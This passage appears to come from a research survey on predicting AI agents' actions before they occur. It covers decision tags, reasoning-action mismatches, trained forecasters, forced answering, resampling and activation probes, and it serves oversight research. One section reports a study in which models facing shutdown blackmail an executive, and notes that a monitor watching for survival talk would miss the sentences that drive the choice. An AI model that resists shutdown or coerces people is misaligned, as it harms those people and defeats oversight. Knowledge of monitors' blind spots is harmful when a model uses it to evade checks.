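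When the tag appeared, it predicted the action at least 98% of the time. But it appeared on the line just before the action, so the lead time was almost zero. Software can still use such a short warning. For example, the shop could require its agent to write a tag before every refund and block the refund tool until a monitor has read the tag. Asking for the tag earlier would give more warning, but Wang's figures don't show how well a stated decision predicts the action when the agent can still change its decision.

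### From the reasons to the decision

A monitor that wants more lead time has to forecast from the agent's reasons, before it states a decision. To test how reliable that would be, Wang had the models write out the numbers behind each choice. Equity is a player's estimated chance of winning the pot. Pot odds are the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after paying:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call).

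If the pot holds 100 chips and a call costs 20, the pot odds are 20/120, or 0.167. The models had to state the equity and the pot odds, restate a fixed rule, and then give a decision. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

In one hand, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its own rule required a raise, because 0.42 is well above 0.217. It called instead, on the grounds that the hand had only "marginal strength".

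Haiku made 1,928 decisions with every line readable. Wang compared each with a reference action, chosen by applying nearly the same rule to a simulated estimate of equity. Haiku's decision differed from the reference in 731 cases, and Wang could trace the cause in 653 of them. Of those, about 38% came from a poor estimate of equity, 29% were close calls, and 33% came from misapplying the rule, so that the decision didn't follow from Haiku's own numbers. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in only 8% of its traceable errors.

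Haiku misapplied the rule in 11.3% of its readable decisions, and DeepSeek in 3.1%. A monitor that took the models' stated numbers at face value and applied the rule to them would have wrongly forecast at least that many. The tag was wrong in 0.7% of cases for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek.

In 99.5% of the 218 cases where Haiku departed from its rule, the rule required a raise and Haiku chose something more cautious. Few of these cases were close, since Haiku's stated equity averaged 0.19 above the level that required a raise. The rule itself may explain some of this pattern, because any departure from a required raise is a cautious one. But Wang also found evidence that hedging contributed. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplied rules fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Of the remaining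 misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

A monitor can correct for a bias like this if it has data on the agent's past behavior. Suppose the refund agent writes that the fault appeared in the first week, that the policy allows an exception, and that the case is "somewhat unusual". A monitor that only applies the policy would forecast a refund, but one that also uses the agent's record of hedging before handovers would give more weight to a handover.

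Reading the policy in an agent's instructions does not replace reading its reasoning. In the main poker runs, some copies received a similar rule but wrote no reasoning. Among copies that wrote no reasoning, Haiku agreed with the reference in 54.6% of decisions with the rule and 53.1% without it, while Flash-Lite agreed in 49.3% with the rule and 55.9% without it. All three models are small or fairly old, so stronger ones may follow a stated rule more closely.

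### Mismatches in phone and tool-using agents

Agents that operate a phone seem to depart from their reasoning more often than Wang's poker players. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, a model that works from screenshots. Three other models read the reasoning for each step and chose the action it implied, 32 times each. In 2,493 steps (25%), the majority vote across these choices differed from the agent's action.

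The judges' mistakes probably account for some of these. The method was right on about 90% of 648 steps that the researchers had sorted by hand. The phone agent also wrote no tag before acting, so the judges had to infer its conclusion from prose, as Wang's parser did.

The mismatches still helped predict mistakes. The agent chose the correct action in 74% of the steps where its reasoning and action agreed, but in only 18% of those where they didn't. In 61% of the 108 mismatches that Qu and colleagues examined more closely, the agent took a different kind of action from the one it had described. In 37%, it took the right kind of action on the wrong part of the screen. In the shop example, this second kind of mismatch would be an agent that decides to refund the kettle but enters another order's number. A monitor that forecast "refund" would be right about the decision but miss the mistake.

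Even for these agents, the finished reasoning largely determined most actions. When Qu and colleagues kept the reasoning fixed and sampled the action many times, most steps produced nearly the same action every time. When the models wrote fresh reasoning for each attempt, their actions varied more than when they acted without reasoning. Much of the randomness therefore enters while the model writes its reasoning. This can make an agent harder to forecast from the task alone, but most of that uncertainty is gone once the reasoning is finished.

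A model may also recognise that it needs a tool and then not use it. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 310 tasks that required outside tools. In one setting, each model only named the tools it would need. In another, it did the task. They scored both by overlap with the correct set of tools:

overlap = tools in both sets / tools in either set.

If a refund requires the order record and the payment record, and the agent looks up only the order, the overlap is 1/2. Nearly every model scored above 96% when naming tools, but their scores for using them varied widely:

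| Model | Naming the tools | Using the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 98.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.6% | 55.9% |

The gap also appeared when no tool was needed. On 398 such tasks, GPT-5 correctly named no tools 94% of the time but completed only 59% of the tasks without calling one. This suggests that, at least for some models, asking an agent in advance which tools it needs would be a poor way to forecast its calls. The two scores come from separate runs, so they don't show models contradicting themselves within a single trace.

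### Forecasting the same agent on a new case

A monitor can also use one run to forecast the decision in another. For example, it might use the agent's explanation of the kettle denial to predict the decision for a customer with the same late fault and no earlier refunds.

Simulatability gain measures how much the explanation helps. A reader sees the original case, the agent's decision and a changed version of the case, and predicts the new decision. The reader then predicts again with the agent's explanation added. The gain is the difference in accuracy:

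gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without.

If the reader is right in 70 of 100 changed cases without the explanation and 76 with it, the gain is 6 percentage points. Because only 30 cases were left to improve on, some researchers divide by that remainder:

normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without) = 0.06/0.30 = 20%.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that explanations helped readers predict the decisions of all 18 models it tested. The models made two-way decisions from short descriptions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms had heart disease. Five other models acted as readers and predicted each model's decision on a changed case, which was a real entry from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% in normalised terms. The researchers reached the same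 conclusion with reasoning traces in place of explanations.

Most of that gain remained when the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The average normalised gain fell from 30–36% to 28–33%.

Some explanations made the forecasts worse. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

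Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of more unusual behaviour and found no gain. They ran models mostly on real user conversations, had another model pick out unexpected responses, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

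Readers then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Adding the model's own explanation helped none of the five readers, which ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. This was true for both Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the trained explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

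Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different tasks. A medical record lists a few features, so an explanation that names the important ones narrows down the possibilities. The unexpected behaviours came from long, varied conversations, and many were mistakes whose causes the model may have been unable to report. Strong readers also had less to gain from explanations, since in a related test on Gemma-3-27B, Claude Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.81 from the conversation alone. Routine refunds resemble the medical records, so explanations would probably help the shop predict them more than strange failures.

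People who read explanations may gain more confidence than accuracy. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4, now an old model, would answer yes-or-no questions related to one it had already answered. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% (14 more correct predictions out of 700), while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

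In the same study, models acting as readers gained much more than people did, about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models first had to decide whether the answer could be inferred, while the people always guessed, so some of the models' improvement may come from abstaining less often.

### Forecasters trained on the agent's own traces

The readers in these studies had no training on the model they were forecasting. Levy and colleagues tested whether training would help. They copied the model they wanted to forecast and trained the copy to produce a score instead of text. The copy read one finished run, including the prompt, reasoning and answer, and forecast how the original would behave in other runs.

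One kind of forecaster predicted whether the model would give the same answer again. If c of n runs on a prompt gave the observed answer, the target was

rerun consistency = (c − 1)/(n − 1).

If the refund agent denies the kettle request in 7 of 10 runs, each denial matches 6 of the other 9, so the score is 0.67.

The other kind predicted how much the answer depended on each passage in the prompt. The target was the share of the original answer's frequency that disappeared when the researchers removed the passage, with negative values set to zero:

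sensitivity = (frequency before − frequency after) / frequency before.

If the agent denies the request in 80% of runs when the record shows four earlier refunds, and in 20% when it doesn't, the sensitivity is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75.

Levy and colleagues tested forecasters for two small models on fact-checking questions and logic puzzles. For one of the models, OLMo-3-7B, they also tested on maths problems. They compared the forecasts with those GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made after reading the same runs. The scores below are rank correlations, where 1 means the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and 0 means the forecast order and the actual order were unrelated.

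| Model | Forecast | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Sensitivity | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Sensitivity | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |

The trained forecasters did better in every comparison and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Levy and colleagues conclude that traces contain information about future behaviour that plain reading misses. Their evidence is strong for rerun consistency, where removing the reasoning from the OLMo forecaster's input lowered its score from 0.568 to 0.316. For sensitivity, the same change lowered the score only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the prompt and answer already contained nearly all the useful information.

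The information that readers missed may be fairly simple. If an agent writes "let me double-check" in every trace, a new reader would take it as doubt, but a trained forecaster would learn to ignore it. Levy and colleagues also trained a network from random weights, with no prior knowledge of language, on fewer than 20,000 traces. It scored 0.477 on rerun consistency, well above GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, probably by relying on surface features such as trace length or question type.

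Results for the separate OLMo datasets also suggest that the type of question mattered. On logic puzzles, the trained forecaster scored 0.627 for rerun consistency, against 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. On fact-checking questions, Claude was slightly ahead, at 0.607 against 0.580, and on maths problems the trained forecaster scored only 0.140. The forecasters also had thousands of labelled examples to learn from and the readers had none, so a reader that had studied some of the model's past runs might close part of the gap.

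Training a different model to make the prediction may work just as well. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other, using the same kind of data. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves, which suggests that they learned from examples of behaviour rather than from special access to their own workings. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a small advantage for self-explanations, so the question remains open. Levy and colleagues got better results with a copy of the original model than with random weights, but they did not test a different trained model.

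The shop could use a trained forecaster once its agent has drafted a denial. If the forecaster predicts that the agent would often decide differently on a rerun, an employee could review the case before the customer hears anything. Levy and colleagues' forecasters only read finished runs, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a partial trace.

The shop would also have to collect its own training data by running past requests several times each. When Levy and colleagues tested forecasters on a kind of question missing from the training data, the scores for rerun consistency were only 0.005 to 0.242. Brief training on the new questions raised them to between 0.193 and 0.539.

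## Stopping or rerunning the reasoning to find when the choice settles

Anyone who can run a model, not just read its output, can test what it would decide at any point in its reasoning. Forced answering makes the model answer immediately, while resampling lets it continue from that point many times. Repeating either test at successive points shows roughly when the choice settles. The two methods can give different results, because an agent that would deny a refund if stopped now may still grant it if it continues.

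### Cutting the trace after each sentence

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, took finished traces and cut each one after every sentence. At each cut they added the marker that ends the model's reasoning, then the opening of an answer. For a tool choice, the opening was the start of a tool call, so that the next word had to be a tool's name. For a trace of n sentences, this gives a sequence of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer without any reasoning. The last switch is

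t* = max{i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁},

the position just before the answer changes for the last time. If it never changes, t* is set to −1.

Suppose the refund agent writes nine sentences after the customer's reply, and the shop forces an answer after each:

| Sentences so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Deny | Deny | Grant | Deny | Deny | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant |
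| Smoothed, k = 3 | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Grant | Grant | Grant |

The forced answer changes three times, and t* is 4. The "grant" after sentence 2 is a brief flip, since the answer goes back to "deny" one sentence later. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Datta and colleagues counted about two such flips per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three on numerical ones.

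To remove brief flips, they accepted a new answer only once it had appeared k times in a row. With k = 3, the flip in the table disappears, but the lasting change to "grant" registers two sentences late. This rule uses only the answers so far, so it also works while the agent is running. The last switch can be identified only after the run ends, because any later sentence could change the answer.

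### How much reasoning follows the last switch

Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries. When it did change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens after the last switch. The smoothed results differ widely between tasks:

| Task | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last switch | Share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 67.0% | 867 | 43% |
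| Numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 | 52% |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 | 45% |
| Choosing a tool | 98.8% | 856 | 57% |

The choice of tool almost never changed, even before smoothing. But the model only had to pick one tool from a list, without filling in details, and many of the choices may have been obvious from the request. For the refund agent, the closest equivalent is the decision to look up the order, which is easy to forecast. The choice between a refund and a denial is probably harder to forecast. The 856 tokens seem to come from only about a dozen traces, since nearly all of the 1,000 tool traces had no switch.

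An answer can settle early and still be wrong. In another test on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, only 5% of the answers were correct, yet 67% of the reasoning came after the last smoothed switch.

Other studies confirm that when the answer settles depends on the task. In *Settle* (2026), 88% of Qwen3-4B's traces on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later check. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used a task that the model had to work through step by step, and fewer than 5% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step.

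The best evidence on an agent's actions comes from the grid task described earlier, where Okcu and colleagues found that the model's preferred direction under forced answering stopped changing about halfway through the trace. In 753 decisions, the model also stated a choice explicitly in the trace, and the forced answer had nearly always settled before that, by a median of 523 tokens. This is far more lead time than the decision tag gave in the poker study. A live monitor could not use all of it, because it could not yet detect that the preference had stopped changing.

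### A sudden jump in confidence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also measured how confident the model was in each forced answer. After each sentence i they recorded pᵢ, the probability of the model's most likely answer. They placed the commitment point at the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

If the confidence after successive sentences is 0.35, 0.38, 0.36, 0.91 and 0.93, the commitment point is the sentence that raises it from 0.36 to 0.91. This point may differ from the last switch, which is the last time the most likely answer changes.

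The model's confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest jump in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Where the largest jump came depended mainly on the model. A Gemma 4 model from Google often committed 13% to 23% of the way through its reasoning, while gpt-oss-20b took until 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and traces in which its confidence rose by less than 0.5. Their results therefore cover only reasoning that made a large difference, and don't show how common abrupt commitment is overall.

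One experiment tested whether the text after the commitment point still mattered by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. When 20% of the numbers after the commitment point were changed, the model kept its answer 95% of the time. When the later text was removed and 20% of the numbers before the commitment point were changed, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. The later text still had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases.

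Scalena and colleagues then trained a probe to recognise the commitment point and stopped the reasoning there. This shortened traces by up to 55%, but the largest cuts reduced accuracy. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, a 39% cut preserved 89% of the original accuracy, and a 26% cut preserved 98%. They did not test agents that use tools, and note that such agents may not have a single commitment point.

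### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Instead of making the model write an answer, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated how likely it was to write each possible answer next. For a question with two answers, they used the difference between the log probabilities:

δ = ln P("yes" | h) − ln P("no" | h).

If an answer has several wordings, their probabilities are added first. If everything else the model might write is ignored, the implied probability of "yes" is σ(δ), where σ is the same function that turns a probe's total into a probability.

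Suppose that, partway through its reasoning, the refund agent has a 0.18 probability of writing "Decision: deny" next and a 0.02 probability of writing "Decision: grant". The remaining 0.80 is the probability that it keeps reasoning. With denial as the "yes" answer, δ = ln(0.18/0.02) = ln 9, or about 2.2, and the implied probability of denial is 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues define the commitment time as the first moment when δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2, an implied probability of about 0.88, and keeps favouring it until it appears. They tested this on Qwen3-4B with a five-line template for working out whether four numbers have an even sum. The model committed an average of 17 to 20 tokens before its answer, depending on the version of the template. Part of that lead is trivial, because the fourth line already contains "even" or "odd" and only the fifth counts as the answer.

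On a second task, comparing two sums, the average lead was 31 tokens. The model was right only 84% of the time, but just before the verdict δ always favoured the answer the model then gave. δ thus tracks the model's choice rather than the correct answer. It also depends on the wordings the researchers choose, and the commitment time can only be calculated after the run ends.

### Running the same prefix many times

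Suppose the refund agent has looked up the order and written, "Four refunds this year is a lot." The shop saves this prefix and lets the agent continue from it 100 times, with a simulated customer and a copy of the database. If 73 runs end in a denial, the estimated probability of denial is 0.73, with a standard error of

√(0.73 × 0.27 / 100) ≈ 0.04.

In the earlier example, 62 of 100 runs started just after the order lookup ended in a denial. The sentence about the four refunds seems to have raised the denial rate by 11 percentage points. But the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the sentence may have had no effect. With 1,000 runs from each prefix, the standard error would fall to about 2 points.

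The reruns need some randomness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that always picks its most likely next token will reproduce the rest of the original trace. All 100 reruns would then agree from the first word onwards, but this would not be evidence that the choice settled early.

### Which sentences change the outcome

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used an early version of this method, trying alternative tokens at each position to find those that led to a very different outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to sentences instead of tokens. They chose one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence in these traces, they ran 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model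 wrote a new one in its place.

The new sentence often repeats the old one in different words, which reveals little about its effect. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only reruns in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. They measured a sentence's importance by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

importance = Σ p′(a) ln(p′(a)/p(a)), summed over the final answers a,

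where p is the distribution of answers with the sentence and p′ the distribution with a different one. Suppose the refund agent denies the request in 73% of runs with the sentence about four refunds, and in 40% with a different sentence. The importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.73) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.27), or about 0.24. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps mattered most. Sentences that carried out calculations mattered less, probably because an earlier plan had already made them likely. Forced answering on the same traces gave a different ranking, with calculations causing the largest shifts.

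Macar and colleagues applied the method to harmful decisions. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. Models often restate an idea after the sentence expressing it is removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing.

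Sentences about self-preservation, such as the model's claim that its survival comes first, took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a much larger effect. In this scenario, a monitor looking for talk of survival would therefore be tracking sentences with little influence on the choice. Macar and colleagues caution that the result doesn't rule out an unstated self-preservation motive.

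The researchers also tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces had an average effect close to zero. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and some types of sentence stopped the blackmail entirely. The model often ignored text that did not fit its own reasoning, so handwritten edits can understate a sentence's influence.

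The hiring decisions described earlier show the difference between predicting a choice and causing it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time, but it had very little effect on the decision because the earlier reasoning had already led the model to reject the candidate. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified did push the model towards rejection.

Bulut argues that studies of this kind don't control for the number of tokens used. A model may succeed more often from a late prefix than from an early one because the late prefix contains a breakthrough, or simply because the model has used more tokens. Bulut compared continuing from a prefix with starting over, using the same total number of tokens, and most apparent turning points disappeared. This weakens the claim that a particular sentence was necessary for the run's result, but it doesn't make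 the resampled probability a worse forecast of the current run.

### Stopping now and going on

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, describe the relation between the two methods mathematically. Let πₜ be the probability that the model's answer is correct if it stops at step t, and Φₜ the probability that its eventual answer is correct if it continues. They prove that

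πₜ − Φₜ = −(the expected total of all later changes in π).

The formula also works for the probability of a denial. If the shop forces an answer just before the refund agent asks when the fault appeared, the agent might deny the refund with probability 0.9, because the order is late and nothing yet supports an exception. If the agent continues, the customer's reply is equally likely to lower that probability to 0.1 or leave it at 0.9, as in the earlier example. Resampling therefore gives 0.5, and the gap between the methods is 0.4.

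From these figures, the forced-answer probability can be expected to fall by 0.4 on average once the customer replies. The resampled probability is equally likely to go from 0.5 to 0.1 or to 0.9, so its average change is zero. If a resampled forecast reliably moved in one direction, that would suggest the simulated customers or tools did not behave like the real ones.

In maths, the two methods often agree. Zhou and colleagues found 379 points at which a small DeepSeek model would have given a correct answer if stopped, and ran four continuations from each. At 348 of these points, all four continuations kept the correct answer. On average, continuing reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses.

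At 90 of these points, the researchers inserted a sentence claiming that the model had made an error and giving a wrong answer. Forced answers right after this sentence were correct 32% of the time. When the model continued reasoning, it detected the problem and ended with the correct answer 94% of the time, almost as often as without the false hint. A monitor that relied on forced answers would have forecast the wrong outcome in most of these runs.

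Forced answering can also miss a change that has already begun. In one problem from Bogdan and colleagues, a model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19 because the leading zero doesn't count, but the model first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decides to convert the number to decimal. In resampled runs, the chance of a correct answer rises sharply at that sentence. A forced answer there is still wrong, because the model has chosen a method that will work but hasn't yet done the calculation.

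For the shop, resampling gives the better forecast of what the agent will do if nobody interferes, while forced answering is more useful for deciding whether to end the reasoning early.

### The effect of the interruption itself

A common objection to forced answering is that it puts the model in an unusual situation, cutting off its reasoning mid-argument and using text it did not write to prompt an answer. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt may push the model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

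How researchers ask for an early answer can matter as much as when they ask. In *VERS* (2026), a model reasoned until four forced answers in a row agreed, which took a median of about 540 tokens. Using that answer gave an accuracy 13.7 percentage points lower than letting the model continue. When the researchers instead ended the reasoning at the same point and let the model write its answer normally, accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so most of the loss came from how they extracted the answer.

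A model given more freedom may also keep deliberating after the researcher tries to stop it. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models, when stopped very early, carry on reasoning in the space meant for the answer, but that gpt-oss-20b gave only a final answer when told to.

*The Last Word Often Wins* found that models given a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy the answer written in it. An answer forced late in a trace may therefore only repeat what a monitor could already read in the text.

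Zhou and colleagues checked how much demanding an answer affected the result. Some of the interrupted traces also produced an answer without the demand, and in 86% of these cases the two answers were either both right or both wrong. This suggests the method is usable for maths, but there is less evidence for agents.

Asking an agent for its decision can change what it does next. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that make bookings through a web browser, where some of the bookings would cause harm. When an agent reached the final review page, the researchers asked it to answer "submit" or "stop" and then let it continue. The question alone reduced harmful bookings by 5 to 12 percentage points. The answer was also an imperfect forecast. In one setting, 14 of the 66 agents that answered "stop" still confirmed the booking. To forecast what the refund agent would do undisturbed, the shop should ask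 a copy and leave the original running.

Resampling avoids an artificial demand because the model continues from its own text as usual. Forecasts from resampling still depend on how realistic the simulated customer and tools are.

### The cost of each method

Forced answering takes little compute at any single point. On multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues generated one token per stop and read off the probabilities of the four answer letters. Testing a whole trace takes one short answer per sentence, plus one at the start. Scalena and colleagues considered this too much compute for live use, so they trained a probe.

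Resampling takes far more compute. The traces in Bogdan and colleagues' study averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Running 100 continuations from every sentence of such a trace takes 14,400 runs, or about 30 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the trace. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analysis after the fact than to live monitoring.

When the reasoning belongs to an agent, the database, web page or files must be restored before each continuation to the state they were in at the point where it starts. *SEAM* did this by replaying the agent's recorded actions on a fresh machine, and all 3,094 replays reached the right page at every step. In a test of coding agents, *Before They Can Solve* (2026) found that repeating the shared early steps took 48% of the running time.

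Researchers can reduce the computation needed by running fewer continuations per prefix. For the hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues ran only one continuation from each sentence, but they used 500 traces per version of each résumé and averaged over similar sentences. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a finished trace partway through, regenerates the rest once and checks whether the answer stays the same. Correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, so a changed answer is a reason to trust the original less.

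The refund shop could resample only for large payments and only at one point, just after the customer's reply. Twenty continuations would give a standard error of at most 0.11. That is enough to tell a nearly certain refund from an even split, but too coarse to measure the effect of one sentence.

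## Forecasting from the model's internal activity

A probe forecasts an agent's decision from the activations inside its neural network. In several studies, probes have predicted a model's answer or refusal better than monitors that read the reasoning. But a probe needs access to these activations, and a probe that works on one model or task often fails on another.

### Building a probe

Suppose the shop runs its own open model and has records of 1,000 refund requests. To forecast denials, it picks a position in the run, such as the last token of the order record, and one layer of the network. It saves the list of activations x at that point for every request and labels each list 1 if the agent went on to deny the refund and 0 if it didn't. It then fits

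p = σ(w·x + b)

to the labels and tests the result on requests it kept aside. The offset b, which the simpler formula given earlier left out, raises or lowers every forecast together.

Suppose a toy network has three activations, x = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), and a probe has w = (1.5, −0.5, 2.0) and b = −1. Then w·x is 1.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 = 2.8. Adding b gives 1.8, so the probability of a denial is σ(1.8), or about 0.86.

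Fitting chooses the w and b that minimize total cross-entropy, which adds −ln p for each denial and −ln(1 − p) for each grant. A forecast of 0.86 adds 0.15 if the agent denies the refund and 1.95 if it grants it.

A real layer has thousands of activations, so a probe has thousands of weights and can easily memorise a few hundred examples. To limit this, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which probes agents' tool calls, penalises large weights. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, compressed the activations to 50 numbers before fitting. The test set also has to contain different requests from the training set, not just different runs of the same requests. If the kettle request appears in both sets, the probe can score well on it by detecting that the request is about kettles.

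The training labels determine what the probe forecasts. A probe trained on labels from the finished run learns to predict the eventual action. Chan and colleagues instead cut each trace after every sentence and made the model answer immediately, so their labels record what the model would do if it stopped deliberating there. Scalena and colleagues also used labels from forced answers to train their probe to find the commitment point. They accepted a final guess only after the probe had reported it several times in a row.

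*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. The probes did better than guessing, but their forecasts were far from certain. On a correlation score where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they reached at least 0.4 at most layers and positions in nearly every model, and they scored highest in late layers near the end of the text.

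### Reading many positions at once

Activations change with every token, and those at the chosen position may carry little information about the decision. The usual solution is to pool activations, combining many positions into one score. Mean pooling averages them, and max pooling keeps the highest values.

An attention probe learns which positions to weigh. It has two lists of weights, q and v. The first sets how much each position counts, and the second sets which way it points:

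score = Σ aⱼ (v·xⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / Σ exp(q·xₖ).

The weights aⱼ always sum to 1. Suppose the refund agent's trace has three positions, with v·x equal to −0.2, 3.0 and 0.1 and q·x equal to 0, 3 and 0. The middle position gets 91% of the weight, so the score is 2.72 and the probability of a denial is 0.94. Plain averaging would give a probability of 0.72, and reading only the last position would give 0.52.

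Boppana and colleagues needed a probe of this kind to predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions from any point in its reasoning. Averaged over all positions, their attention probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 32% for a linear probe on single positions and about 28% for chance. An attention probe trained on shuffled answers also scored 28%, which suggests that the real probe's accuracy came from information already in the network and not from the probe learning to solve the questions. The gap between the two probes may be somewhat exaggerated, because they trained the linear probe with settings they had tuned for the attention probe.

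*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in predictions of harmful replies from seven reasoning models. Across 28 combinations of model and training data, last-token probes averaged an AUROC of 0.720, compared with 0.913 for mean pooling and 0.925 for max pooling. The last-token forecast changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, so a monitor that used it would constantly raise and cancel alarms.

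Reading a single position can still work if the researcher chooses it well. Chan and colleagues' linear probes did well using only the last token of each sentence, where the model was about to reply. These probes also had to distinguish only refusing from complying.

### When the text lags behind the network

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from a prefix of its reasoning: an attention probe, forced answering, and a text monitor (Gemini 2.5 Flash). They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions cover 57 subjects and mostly require recall. The harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

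They trained one probe per layer on random prefixes of MMLU traces, so that each probe could forecast at any point in a trace. They reported the layer that did best on the test questions, which slightly overstates the probe's performance.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, and the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues quantified this difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. For example, if a monitor's accuracy rises from 30% to 100% while a probe's rises from 80% to 100%, the average slopes are 0.7 and 0.2, and the gap is 0.5.

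| Model and questions | Probe against text monitor | Forced answering against text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means that the text and the network's internal activity became informative at the same rate, not that the two forecasts were equally accurate. The probes were not trained on GPQA questions, so poor transfer could have shrunk their gap on GPQA. But forced answering needs no training, and its gap for R1 was just as small. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap on the hard questions was still about half as large as on the easy ones, so only R1 showed a clean contrast between the two.

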